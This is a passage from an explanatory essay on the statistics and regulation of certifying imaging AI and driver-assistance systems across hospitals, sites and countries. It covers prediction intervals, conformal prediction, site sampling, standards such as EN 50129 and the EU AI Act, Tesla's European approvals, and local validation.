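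*Multivariate meta-analysis of individual participant data* gives the general formula for the prediction interval, μ ± t · √(τ² + SE²), where SE is the standard error of the mean. To allow for the uncertainty in τ², t has two fewer degrees of freedom than the number of studies. This widens the interval in the example by only a fraction of a point. The paper also recommends the prediction interval as the best way to express how consistently a model performs in new populations.

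A normal distribution fits percentages badly near 100%. If the mean in the example were 95%, the upper limit would be 102%. Researchers therefore often work with the logarithm of the odds, which has no maximum. *Deep learning for detecting early gastric cancer with white-light endoscopy* does this and models sensitivity and specificity jointly, because a hospital with a lower threshold has higher sensitivity and lower specificity.

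### More patients or more hospitals

If each hospital tests only 100 patients with the disease, each result also has a sampling error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The table shows what different designs would achieve if the true mean is 90% and the true standard deviation between hospitals is 3 points.

| Hospitals | Patients with the disease at each | 95% confidence interval for the mean | 95% prediction interval for a new hospital |
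|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 87.0% to 93.0% | 82.6% to 97.4% |
| 10 | unlimited | 87.9% to 92.1% | 82.9% to 97.1% |
| 20 | 100 | 88.0% to 92.0% | 83.4% to 96.6% |
| 100 | 100 | 89.2% to 90.8% | 84.0% to 96.0% |

Adding ten hospitals with 100 patients each narrows both intervals more than adding an unlimited number of patients at the first ten. Even with a hundred hospitals, the prediction interval is 12 points wide, because more data can't remove real differences between hospitals. It would become much narrower only if the detector performed more evenly across hospitals.

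*External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* gives a clinical example with many patients and few sites. A model that predicts blood clots in the leg veins was tested in 12 studies with 10,014 patients, 1,897 of whom had a clot. On average, it predicted 1.02 times the actual number of clots. The reported 95% interval runs from 0.79 to 1.32, whereas the margin of error would have been about 4% if all the patients had come from one population.

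Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) met the same problem in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, where language models read hazard statements from web pages about chemicals. They submitted nine substances ten times to each of three models. Counting each call as separate evidence, they put the best model's pfd between 0.0005 and 0.036. Counting substances instead raised the upper figure to 0.335, about nine times as high.

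### Counting the sites that pass

A certifier who doesn't want to assume a normal distribution can count the sites that meet the target. The calculation is the same as for a run of failure-free demands, with sites in place of demands. If a share g of all sites misses the target, the chance that K randomly chosen sites all meet it is (1 − g)^K. For g = 0.1, this chance falls below 5% at K = 29. So if 29 random sites all meet the target, the certifier can be 95% confident that at least 90% of all sites do. Making the same claim for 99% of sites requires 299 random sites that all meet the target.

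If an AI system passes at all ten hospitals where it is tested, the result supports a claim about only 74% of hospitals. If it passes at all three of three, the result supports a claim about 37%. These percentages stay the same even if each hospital tests a million patients. RBfracture, the fracture detector, was tested at three hospitals.

With the normal model, the ten hospitals in the example above are enough for 95% confidence that at least 90% of hospitals have a sensitivity above about 83%. A claim of this kind would take 29 hospitals by counting. The normal model needs fewer only because it assumes that sensitivity follows a bell curve across hospitals. But a detector may fail badly on one make of scanner, which would put the hospitals that own it in a separate cluster far below the rest. If 5% of hospitals own that scanner, there is a 60% chance that none of the ten does, in which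 case their results would not reveal the cluster.

Each site also has to show that it meets the target, which for a pfd of 0.001 takes about 3,000 failure-free cases. A site that misses the target still has up to a 5% chance of passing that test. Allowing for this raises the number of sites from 29 to 31, with about 93,000 cases in total. Without that allowance, the claim about 90% of sites takes 46 sites if one is allowed to fail and 61 if two are.

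Small markets need fewer test sites because the tested sites make up a larger share of the market. If a product has only 40 customers and 18 chosen at random all pass, we can be 95% confident that at least 36 of the 40 meet the target.

Such a certificate is more useful to a health service than to any one hospital. If 500 hospitals use the product and the claim is true, up to 50 of them may still miss the target, and the certificate does not show which ones.

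### Published spreads for imaging AI

Researchers need results for the same version of a product at many sites to estimate its τ², and hardly anyone publishes these. Most published spreads come from meta-analyses and also include differences between algorithms, as do the prediction intervals Alexopoulos and colleagues found for brain haemorrhage.

The table compares four more reviews. The first three cover imaging: *Radiomics Applied to the Diagnosis of Peripheral Nerve Disorders*, *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning* (on macular degeneration, an eye disease), and *Deep learning models for pancreatic cancer detection on CT*. The last, *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, is included for comparison because it covers warning systems that do not depend on images.

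| Task | Studies | Measure | Average and 95% confidence interval | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nerve disorders | 16 | AUC | 0.888 (0.859–0.919) | Prediction interval 0.801–0.978 |
| Macular degeneration | 14 | Specificity | 0.93 (0.86–0.96) | Studies from 0.66 to 1.00 |
| Pancreatic cancer | – | Specificity | 0.96 (0.92–0.98) | Studies from 0.70 to 1.00 |
| Sepsis | 34 | AUC | 0.913 (0.887–0.933) | Prediction interval 0.660–0.983 |

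A system at the low end of the sepsis interval is only moderately better than guessing, although the average looks excellent and its confidence interval is narrow. The ranges for the eye disease and pancreatic cancer are not prediction intervals. They include sampling error and tend to widen as a review adds studies.

The figures for nerve disorders are inconsistent. The review reports no variation between studies beyond sampling error (τ² = 0), which in the formula would give a prediction interval of roughly 0.86 to 0.92, almost the same as the confidence interval. The reported prediction interval is more than twice as wide, so either it or the estimate of zero comes from a different method.

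Many reviews report only I², the percentage of the variation in results that is not due to sampling error. I² is a poor substitute for τ² because it depends on the number of patients in each study. In the example with a between-site standard deviation of 3 points, I² is 50% if each hospital tests 100 patients with the disease and 99% if each tests 10,000, though the hospitals differ by the same amount in both cases. So the I² of 96% for specificity in the pancreatic cancer review doesn't show how large the differences are. The variation is not always large. *Deep learning for cardiac MRI* found an I² of 34% for sensitivity across seven studies, which was not statistically significant, but 80% for specificity.

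Some researchers do test one model across sites, mostly outside imaging, by training on all centres but one, testing on the one left out, and repeating this for each centre. *Development of a nomogram for identifying prevalent medication discrepancy* did this with four dialysis centres of 70 to 100 patients each. The AUCs were 0.63, 0.79, 0.46 and 0.77. Applying the prediction formula to these four figures gives an interval from about −0.1 to 1.4, which covers every possible AUC. Four centres were enough to show that the model is unreliable, but too few to predict its performance at a fifth.

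The reporting guideline *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* includes an example in which two models were tested across 13 regions of the UK, with a prediction interval for each performance measure. A maker of imaging AI could report such intervals for its product.

### Conformal prediction for a new site

Conformal prediction attaches a guarantee to each answer. Instead of one diagnosis, the system returns a set of possible diagnoses, and the set contains the right one with a stated probability, called the coverage. The usual version for 95% coverage works as follows:

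1. Collect calibration cases with known answers that played no part in training.
2. Give each case a score for how badly the right answer fits the model's output, such as one minus the probability that the model gave it.
3. Find the threshold that about 95% of the scores do not exceed.
4. For a new patient, return every diagnosis whose score is at or below the threshold.

If the new patient comes from the same distribution as the calibration cases, their score is equally likely to take any rank among the others, so the guarantee holds however bad the model is. A bad model returns larger sets. This argument fails when the patient comes from another hospital. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports results for five kidney-disease models with a 90% coverage target. Coverage was between 80% and 98% on data from the same source as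 the calibration cases, but between 21% and 25% on patients from another database. Choosing at random between the two possible answers would have been right half the time. The models used tabular data, not images, but the ranking argument is the same.

*Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) applies the ranking to groups, such as hospitals. It assumes that the calibration sites and the new site are exchangeable, meaning any ordering of them is equally likely. With K calibration sites, each site gets a weight of 1/(K + 1), split equally among its cases. The remaining 1/(K + 1) represents the new site and is assigned to an infinitely bad score. The threshold is the 95th percentile of the weighted scores.

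With fewer than 19 calibration sites, more than 5% of the weight is at infinity, so the threshold is infinite too. Every set then contains every diagnosis, which makes it correct but useless. In *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018) found a similar limit for two-sided intervals, such as a blood pressure range. Two of their methods need at least 39 groups for 95% coverage, however many cases each group has.

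Lee and colleagues simulated how having few groups affects coverage, with a target of 80%. With 20 groups, half of them used for calibration, their method covered 85.5% of new cases, which is safe but makes the intervals wider than necessary. Leaving out the infinite score narrowed the intervals but lowered coverage to 76.6%. With 100 groups, both versions were close to the target, at 81.3% and 79.5%.

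The guarantee applies to one random patient at one random new site, averaged over sites. A product could meet a 90% target by covering 99% of patients at nine hospitals out of ten and 10% at the tenth. *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (Duchi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) offers a stronger guarantee. For example, with a probability of at least 90%, the sets cover at least 95% of the patients sampled at the new site. One of the paper's methods finds the threshold that covers 95% of patients at each calibration site, then uses a high value among those thresholds. For a 90% probability, nine calibration sites are enough, and the method uses the highest of the nine thresholds.

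Nine sites are fewer than the 29 from the count of passing sites because the 90% probability is an average over all the sets of nine sites that researchers might have drawn. If they happened to draw nine easy hospitals, the true probability for the next one is below 90%. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) criticises the usual conformal guarantee for the same weakness. The 29 sites give 95% confidence that the true probability is at least 90%.

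Duchi and colleagues also prove that no useful method can guarantee coverage at one particular site without data from it or further assumptions. A hospital therefore can't turn a guarantee about random sites into one about itself. Duchi and colleagues use a little information from the new site to make the prediction sets smaller. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) likewise deals with a new group from which researchers have already seen some cases.

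Another proposal is to reweight the calibration cases to resemble the new hospital's. *Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning* (2026) recommends this for brain scans from several centres, weighting each case by how common its kind of input is at the new centre relative to the calibration data. For raw images, the weights would in practice have to depend on coarser features such as scanner type, so they could still fail to correct for a within-class shift.

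### Training for sites not yet seen

Domain generalisation is the branch of machine learning that trains models to work on data sources, called domains, that are absent from the training set. Many researchers in the field assume that the training domains and future ones are drawn from one distribution over domains. This is the random-effects assumption without the requirement that the distribution be normal.

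Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, consider a distribution over domains, such as candidate hospitals. They object to training for the best average, which can leave some domains with terrible results, and to training for the worst imaginable domain, which makes a model too cautious. Instead, they choose a share of domains, such as 90%, and train the model to minimise the loss (a measure of error) that this share of domains stays below. To estimate this loss from a limited number of training domains, they smooth the observed losses into a curve that extends beyond the worst one seen.

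Eastwood and colleagues tested this on animal photographs from wildlife cameras, with 243 cameras for training and 48 others for testing. Ordinary training gave an average loss of 1.31, but 10% of the cameras had a loss above 2.73. Training for the 90% level reduced these figures to 0.98 and 1.81. They could not measure such tails on the standard benchmarks with only four or six domains.

*How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) works out how many domains a learner needs to find a model whose error stays below a target on all but a small share of new domains. The paper uses two hypothetical models to show why average error is a bad guide. One has an error of 30% on every domain, and the other has no errors on half the domains and 50% on the rest. Ordinary training picks the second because its average error is 25%. The paper's method picks the first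 because its error on its worst training domain is lower.

With n training domains, the share of new domains on which their method misses the target is at most of the order of

(d · log² n + log(1/δ)) / n

with confidence 1 − δ. Here d measures how freely the learner can choose a model that does well on some domains and badly on others. If all the domains are similar, d is 1. They also prove that no method can do much better in general. The result assumes that at least one available model does well on every domain, and that each training domain supplies enough cases to measure its error.

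When a finished model is tested on fresh sites, the first term disappears because the learner is no longer choosing among models. That leaves log(1/δ)/n, which for 95% confidence and 29 sites is 3.0/29, or about 10%, the same answer as the count. The first term applies when the same sites are used to choose the model and to evaluate it. A maker whose model does well at all 29 hospitals it was trained on therefore can't claim what the same result at 29 new hospitals would support. *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (2022) reaches a related conclusion, that the risk of overfitting is higher when the goal is to work on new domains, so a simpler model may do better there.

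Sites can't fully replace cases either. *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (2026) finds that each domain needs a minimum number of cases, even with unlimited domains. It also cites work in which a few training domains are enough if they differ sufficiently from one another. That might partly explain why Yu and colleagues found no significant benefit from training on more institutions, if the institutions in those studies were much alike.

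### Sites that volunteer

All these guarantees depend on the tested sites being a random sample of future sites, and in practice they almost never are. Hospitals join studies because they have a research department, digital archives and staff who can label images, which favours large teaching hospitals. Companies test driverless cars where the weather, roads and local authorities suit them. *Multivariate meta-analysis of individual participant data* limits its prediction interval to new studies "similar to those included", so the interval may not apply to a small rural hospital.

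Suppose that 30% of hospitals are like the volunteers, and 29 volunteers all pass. This result supports a claim about 90% of that group, which is 27% of all hospitals. It supports no claim about the 70% of hospitals that are unlike the volunteers, and adding more volunteers doesn't change that.

Researchers can make the selection worse when they analyse the data. *Development and internal validation of a clinical prediction model for serious complications*, on emergency abdominal surgery, calculated prediction intervals for a new centre from seven of its 11 centres, because the other four had contributed fewer than 50 patients each. Excluding small centres makes the estimates more stable, but their results are probably the hardest to predict. In *The value of artificial intelligence in ultrasound imaging for predicting molecular subtypes*, 13 of 16 breast ultrasound studies used a single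 centre. Those 13 had an average specificity of 83%, compared with 67% for the three multicentre studies. Three studies of different algorithms are weak evidence, but the gap is in the direction we would expect if the objection were right.

The most direct approach is to draw the sites at random, which is possible where one body runs or licenses all of them. For example, the survey of 498 British mammography machines could provide the list to draw from. Some of the chosen sites will refuse, and a cautious certifier would count each refusal as a failure. With two refusals and no real failures, supporting the claim about 90% of sites takes 61 sites instead of 29. Random sampling is expensive, but the maker pays for it only once, whereas an unrepresentative sample gives every excluded hospital a figure that doesn't apply to it.

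A maker who can't sample at random can narrow the claim to the kinds of hospital that the volunteers represent, such as those above a certain size with one of the tested scanners. Hospitals outside this group then at least know that the certificate doesn't cover them. The maker could also model how performance depends on size, scanner and patients, and use the model to predict results at other kinds of hospital. That works only if the sample includes some hospitals of each kind, and each characteristic added to the model increases the number of sites needed, because it is one more quantity to estimate from a few dozen results.

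*Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching* (2019) raises the more basic objection that researchers can realistically collect too few domains for an informative estimate of average performance over all domains, so they have to assume something about future domains anyway. This is right for the four or five domains of a typical experiment, but less convincing for a product with hundreds of customers, where it is feasible to sample 29 or more sites at random and the random sampling replaces most of the assumptions.

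A biased sample can still refute a claim. If the hospitals that volunteer are more alike than hospitals in general, their spread understates the spread across all hospitals. A prediction interval of 83% to 97% among teaching hospitals is then enough to reject a certificate of 90% everywhere. But selection doesn't always make a model look better. Eastwood and colleagues warn that the test cameras in their wildlife benchmark may not be random draws either, because its designers tend to choose harder test domains.

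For driverless cars, the number of sites is a bigger obstacle than their selection. If an operator's cars meet the target in all four cities where it operates, the count supports a claim about 47% of cities. Treating city districts as sites would give a larger sample, but districts of one city share its climate and traffic laws, so the claim would apply only to other districts of that city. If operators open in the easiest cities first, the next city will probably be safer than an estimate that treats their current cities as a random sample of all cities would suggest, and the last ones will be more dangerous.

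## Certification rules and checks at each site

None of the main rules for safety systems, medical devices or cars requires a maker to choose its test sites at random. Regulators and standards committees handle differences between sites by dividing the work between a body that approves the product and the people who put it to use. The table shows how six regimes divide this work.

| Regime | Approval of the product | Check at each place of use |
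|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, electronic safety functions | Optional certificate for a component | Engineers who rely on a component's past record must show that the conditions match |
| EN 50129, railway signalling | One safety case for the product, one for each type of application | A further safety case for each installation |
| US laboratory tests | Once, by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Each laboratory verifies the test before using it |
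| US imaging AI | Once, by the FDA | None required |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | One assessment for the whole EU | Users must monitor the system but need not measure its accuracy first |
| EU vehicle rules, new technology | Provisionally in one country, then by an EU vote | Each country may accept or refuse the provisional approval |

### Records from earlier use and safety cases in layers

Salako and colleagues describe IEC 61508 as letting engineers rely on a component's record elsewhere (an argument known as "proven in use") only if the system and its conditions of use are identical. Part 2 of the 2010 edition is slightly less strict and also accepts earlier conditions that are "sufficiently close" to the new ones. It sets no numerical threshold for this, but it requires engineers to analyse the effect of any differences. The conditions include the environment, the functions in use,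 the configuration and the connections to other systems.

Salako and colleagues have some sympathy with the complaint that the strict version, which discards the old record, is too harsh. Small changes can make a system far less reliable, but they rarely do, so the old record is still relevant, though less so. Discarding it does the most harm when the required failure rate is so low that nobody can collect enough new evidence. This argument is weaker for learned components. In Grampian, for example, one software upgrade roughly tripled the AI's recall rate.

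EN 50129, the European standard for electronic signalling systems, has three kinds of safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe). In a typical project they would cover the following:

- The generic product safety case covers a computer that controls signals and points, whatever railway buys it.
- The generic application safety case covers that computer set up for the signalling rules of one national railway.
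- The specific application safety case covers one station with its own track layout. It has one part for the design and another for the physical installation.

Each case builds on the one before it, so the engineers at the station don't have to prove again that the computer works. The earlier cases impose restrictions called application conditions, such as a maximum temperature or a maintenance interval. The engineers must show that the station meets each condition or pass it on to the railway that will operate the station.

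An imaging product could follow the same pattern. The trained model would be the product, its use on emergency chest X-rays from listed scanners would be the generic application, and one hospital's installation would be the specific application. The routing fault in Dublin would have fallen under the safety case for the specific application. Signalling engineers can list most of the conditions that matter at a station, but an imaging model may depend on something that nobody would think to list, such as a metal token in the corner of an X-ray. A hospital's safety case would therefore need tests on its own images as well as a checklist.

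### American laboratories and American radiology departments

US law comes closest to requiring local validation (checking an approved product on a site's own data before use) for blood tests and other laboratory work. Rules under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments apply to all but the simplest tests. A laboratory that introduces an unmodified, FDA-cleared test must first show that it can match the maker's figures for accuracy, precision and the range of values the test can report. It must also check that the maker's normal values are "appropriate for the laboratory's patient population". If it modifies the test, it must establish the performance figures itself, which takes much more work.

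The check on normal values can be so small that it often misses a moderate mismatch with the local population, though it reliably catches a gross one. A widely used laboratory guideline recommends testing 20 healthy people and accepting the maker's range if no more than two fall outside it. The range should contain 95% of healthy people, and if it does, the laboratory has about a 92% chance of accepting it. The chance is still 21% if the range contains only 80% because the local population is different, and about 1 in 5,000 if it contains only half.

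Pathology laboratories do something similar with slide scanners. *Digital pathology and artificial intelligence in breast and gynecologic oncology* (Polit, Bahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes how the FDA first approved a system for making primary diagnoses from scanned slides in 2017. The College of American Pathologists still recommends that each laboratory compare on-screen and glass-slide diagnoses for at least 60 cases. Even if all 60 agree, the true rate of disagreement could be almost 5%.

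Radiology departments don't have to test AI at their own sites. The FDA clears most imaging AI by comparing it with a similar device already on the market, and the clearance covers every hospital in the country. In mammography, federal rules require a medical physicist to evaluate a new X-ray machine when it is installed, after major repairs, and every year, but no one has to measure how well an AI reads that machine's images.

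A predetermined change control plan lets a maker carry out planned changes to a product after FDA clearance without a new application, if the FDA accepts the plan. The plan describes the changes the maker intends to make, how it will test each one and what the risks are. The FDA's guidance distinguishes changes that reach every copy of the product from changes that differ between sites, so a plan could in principle allow a different threshold at each hospital. However, this route doesn't require anyone to check whether a site needs changes.

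### The setting of use in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, handles differences between sites mainly through requirements on data. Under Article 10(4), the datasets for a high-risk system must take into account the particular "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" where people are meant to use it. Under Article 42(1), regulators presume that a maker has met this requirement if it trained and tested the system on data that reflect that setting.

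The presumption concerns the data, not the results. A maker that collects X-rays from hospitals in every EU country could meet Article 10(4) even if it finds a miss rate of 6% at one hospital and 25% at another, although Article 15 separately requires an appropriate level of accuracy. The Act also doesn't specify how broad or narrow a setting should be. "Emergency departments in Europe" is a setting, and so is one emergency department in Dublin.

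A maker needs one conformity assessment for the whole EU. For systems that keep learning in service, changes that the maker planned and documented at that assessment do not require a new one, much as under the American plans. Under Article 26, hospitals and other users must monitor the system and, where they control the input data, make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. They do not have to measure the system's accuracy before using it.

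In 2026, lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). Most of these duties will not apply directly to cars, but the EU has to take them into account when it writes its vehicle rules.

### One driver-assistance system in twelve countries

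Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval regulation covers technology that the existing rules don't allow. The maker must show that the technology is at least as safe as the rules require. One country can then approve it provisionally for its own roads, and other countries can accept that approval. The European Commission can extend it to the whole EU after a committee of member states votes.

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, gave Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) such an approval on 10 April 2026, as CNA's *Tesla's supervised self-driving software gets Dutch okay, first in Europe* reports. The software steers, brakes and accelerates on motorways and city streets while the driver watches the road. In Europe, Tesla has since renamed it Tesla Assisted Driving.

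RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs over more than 3,000 hours, on test tracks and public roads. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with the system, and compared the cars that had it with recent Teslas that didn't. Tesla's much larger American record would count for little under a "proven in use" rule, because RDW doesn't consider the American and European versions comparable.

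RDW's explanation does not divide the 1.8 million kilometres by country or road condition. In *Questions regarding the Approval of FSD Supervised*, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, asked whether anyone had tested the system in other member states before the approval. The answer affects how well the record applies to those countries. Assuming 1% of the distance, or 18,000 kilometres, was on snow or ice, driving that distance without a failure would rule out only failure rates above one in 6,000 kilometres.

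After the approval, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas drove about 24 million kilometres without what RDW calls "relevant incidents". If those kilometres were typical of future Dutch driving, the rate of such incidents would be below one in 8 million kilometres at 95% confidence. But the cars had driven only about 600 kilometres each, all since April, so the record doesn't cover winter. It also reflects the software together with attentive drivers, who could take over whenever it made a mistake.

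Finland did not accept the approval at once. Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, asked whether a driver could regain control on a slippery road when the steering wheel is already moving, and how the system overtakes on winding roads with hidden dips. It also questioned a setting that let drivers exceed the speed limit by up to 50%, because such speeds could create situations that were not covered in the system's training. Tesla's drivers had tested the system in Finland for several years under test permits, but Traficom's account gives no Finnish failure rate. The check relied on documents, discussions with Tesla and RDW, and experience from these trials, whereas laboratories verifying a blood test must take measurements.

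In November, RDW approved Tesla's request to reduce the speed margin from 50% to 10%, according to Afonso (2026), *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*. Later that month, it approved stricter driver monitoring, requiring hands on the wheel above 130 km/h, according to UA.News' *Italy preliminarily approves Tesla Assisted Driving*. Tesla dropped the words "Full Self-Driving" after Germany's transport ministry called the name misleading. Questions from other countries may therefore have improved the product for everyone, including drivers in the Netherlands, which had already approved it.

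Finland then accepted the approval, with a warning that snowfall, slush or dirty cameras may limit the system. Fakti.bg's *Finland approves Tesla assisted driving* quotes a Traficom specialist who wanted drivers to have the system before the harsh winter weather. Finland has between 8,000 and 9,000 compatible cars. If each drove 600 kilometres, they would cover about 5 million kilometres in total, and having no serious failures over that distance would rule out only rates above about one per 1.7 million kilometres. So Finland will learn quickly if the system copes badly with snow, but driving there can't by itself show that serious failures are very rare.

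Italy became the twelfth country to approve the system. EU-wide approval needs votes from 15 countries with at least 65% of the EU's population, and the first eleven countries to approve the system have 15.5%. According to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), the committee may vote on 15 December. If the proposal fails, RDW expects that the approval would remain valid in the Netherlands and that other countries could still decide for themselves, but Fakti.bg reports that the national approvals could lapse. Under Article 39, a provisional approval ends six months after the Commission formally refuses it, so whether the approvals lapse may depend on whether the Commission issues a refusal or merely fails to get a majority.

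### What one hospital can measure

A hospital that wants to check a product's sensitivity needs patients who have the disease. If the sensitivity is s and the hospital wants a margin of error of d at 95% confidence, it needs about

n = 1.96² · s(1 − s) / d²

positive cases. For a sensitivity near 90% and a margin of five percentage points, this is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or 139 cases. If 1% of scans show the disease, the hospital has to collect about 13,900 scans to find them.

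| Margin of error | Positive cases | Scans at 1% prevalence | Time at 5,000 scans a year | Time at 50,000 scans a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 35 | 3,500 | 8 months | 4 weeks |
| ±5 points | 139 | 13,900 | 2.8 years | 3 months |
| ±2 points | 865 | 86,500 | 17 years | 21 months |

The Dublin hospital knew of 35 incidental clots from four months of scans, so it would need about 16 months to collect 139. False alarms are much easier to measure. The 13,900 scans include more than 13,700 without clots, enough to measure a specificity near 90% to within half a point, and even 139 such scans would measure it to within five points. A local test on consecutive patients therefore detects extra false alarms long before it detects extra misses.

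A hospital can avoid the wait by taking known positive cases from its archive and adding an equal number of healthy ones, for a total of 278 scans. If a radiologist needs five minutes to confirm each answer, this takes about 23 hours, compared with more than 1,100 hours for 13,900 scans. Makers usually do the same. Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, report that about half the cases in studies for regulatory approval show the disease, mainly because realistic proportions would need very large samples.

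An archive test misses the hardest cases, because its positive cases are the ones that radiologists noticed, and older images may come from a scanner that the hospital no longer uses. Its share of ill patients also differs from the clinic's, which changes the percentage of alarms that are correct. If a product has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, nine in ten of its alarms are correct in a test set where half the patients are ill. In a clinic where 1% are ill, 1,000 patients produce nine correct alarms and 99 false ones, so only 8% are correct. The hospital has to recalculate this figure from its own prevalence.

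A hospital can also run a simpler check of whether the product is badly wrong at its site. For example, if the maker claims a sensitivity of 90%, the hospital could test it on 30 known positive cases and stop the installation if the product misses seven or more.

| True sensitivity at the hospital | Chance that the test stops the installation |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 80% | 39% |
| 70% | 84% |
| 60% | 98% |

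This test would almost certainly have revealed the loss of sensitivity to oedema at Stanford, where the network found one of 121 cases. It would probably not detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%, which doubles the number of missed patients.

Checks at a single site cannot reliably find failures that are rare at every site. A hospital that reads 50,000 scans a year has a 61% chance of seeing no cases of a failure that occurs once in 100,000 scans, and a single case would look like bad luck. Two hundred such hospitals would see about 100 cases a year between them, but somebody could find the pattern only if the hospitals reported their cases in one place and in a common format.

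### The dispute over local validation

Klontzas and colleagues, writing for the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, advise radiologists to validate AI tools beyond the CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU requirements. The validation data should be independent of the tool's development and reflect the hospital's own scanning protocols and patients. They rate the evidence for this advice as moderate. They also want results for vulnerable groups of patients and an estimate of local disease frequency.

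Correcting the maker's figures for local disease frequency assumes that sensitivity and specificity are fixed properties of the test. Neither depends mathematically on how common the disease is, but sensitivity does depend on which cases a hospital sees, as the haemorrhage detector's trouble with small bleeds showed. The hospital therefore also has to run the product on its own cases.

*From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* makes the more ambitious proposal. Each hospital would keep a profile of every AI product it uses, modelled on its antibiotic-resistance tables. The profile would list sensitivity, false alarms and missed cases by scanner, protocol, patient group and care setting, along with the operating threshold and the number of alerts. Hospitals would build and use it in four steps:

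1. Test the product on representative local data before installing it.
2. If the results are poor, adjust the threshold where the maker allows it, or restrict the kinds of scan on which staff use the product.
3. After installation, watch for new scanners, software versions and protocols, and for disagreements with radiologists.
4. Give a group of radiologists, physicists, computing staff and safety managers responsibility for the results, including the power to switch the product off.

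Under the proposal, hospitals should expect to test the product, and they can sometimes adjust a threshold if the product's specifications allow it. Retraining the model will almost always require the maker and a regulator, because otherwise each hospital could end up with its own unapproved medical device.

The article is an opinion piece, so it doesn't show that hospitals with such a profile catch more errors. It also acknowledges that its comparison is imperfect, because laboratories measure antibiotic resistance with standard methods, whereas the right answers for scans can be late, subjective or wrong. Checking every case is unrealistic, so hospitals would look mainly at disagreements, overruled alerts and cases that caused harm. That sample can reveal faults but can't give a failure rate, because nobody checks the cases where the radiologist and the AI made the same mistake.

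The first argument for central certification is that it requires less data. If 500 hospitals each collect 139 positive cases, they need 69,500 in total, while a sample of about 30 hospitals would need 4,170 and would give more information about the spread between sites. Local testing would also be hardest for small hospitals. A hospital with 5,000 scans a year needs almost three years to gather the evidence a large one gathers in three months, and it is less likely to employ a physicist or a data scientist. Klontzas and colleagues favour local testing but object to a "buyer beware" approach that leaves radiologists to interpret makers' figures without guidance.

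Weak tests also lead to arbitrary decisions. Suppose a product has 90% sensitivity at 450 hospitals and 80% at the other 50, and all 500 run the test with 30 positive cases. About 12 of the good sites would stop the installation by chance, and about 20 of the poor ones would also stop it. The other 30 or so poor sites would go ahead with a result that seems to confirm the maker's claim. That may be worse than having no result, because staff would be less alert.

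Small hospitals can reduce this problem by sharing their results. Guidelines for antibiotic tables recommend leaving out any bacterium with fewer than 30 samples, and hospitals with too few can combine several years of data or pool theirs with neighbouring hospitals. Even 30 samples give a margin of error of about 11 points when the true figure is 90%, so hospitals have long worked with rough local estimates. Ten small hospitals with the same scanner model and software version could reasonably combine their AI results too. But if one of them had a different scanner, the pooled result could hide poor performance there.

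Central testing could not have found the Dublin routing fault, and a certificate issued before the Grampian upgrade could not have covered that upgrade. Both were local events that a site can detect with little effort from its own counts.

The dispute therefore depends mostly on how much performance differs between sites. If sensitivities at different hospitals typically lie within three points of 90%, a local test with a five-point margin adds little to a good central estimate. If some hospitals are 20 points below the rest, as one was for hand fractures, a local test of 30 cases will usually reveal it. Published results include both small and large losses, and makers rarely publish enough results per product for a hospital to know which to expect.

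### Four forms of certificate

The hypothetical detector from the first section illustrates what different certificates would mean for the hospitals that rely on them. It meets the regulator's limit at site A but exceeds it at site B, which has many poor images, and at site C, which has another manufacturer's scanner.

| Form of certificate | Result for the detector | Work at each site | Main weakness |
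|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled profile | Passes on an equal mix of A and B | None | B exceeds the limit without knowing it |
| One claim per site | A passes, B and C fail | About 3,000 labelled images | Too expensive for small sites, and an upgrade can invalidate it |
| Stated range of profiles | Passes for sites within the range, which excludes B and C | Count the poor images and check the scanner | Differences that the range does not mention |
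| General claim with site checks and monitoring | Passes if enough sampled sites meet the limit | A small labelled test, then continuous monitoring | Moderate losses can go unnoticed |

A certificate for one pooled profile is similar to what the FDA and the European system issue for imaging AI today, although makers report sensitivity and specificity rather than a pfd. It works well if sites hardly differ, and it gives small hospitals the same information as large ones. But it gives a site like B no warning, however large the pool.

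A separate claim for each site gives the most direct answer, and EN 50129 shows that an industry can work this way. With 3,000 labelled images per site and up to six failures allowed, site A would pass about 87% of the time and site B about 1%. Testing 500 hospitals would take 1.5 million labelled images, and the count would start again after every software change. Railways can manage this much testing because they build few stations, change them slowly, and can check a signalling computer against a clear right answer.

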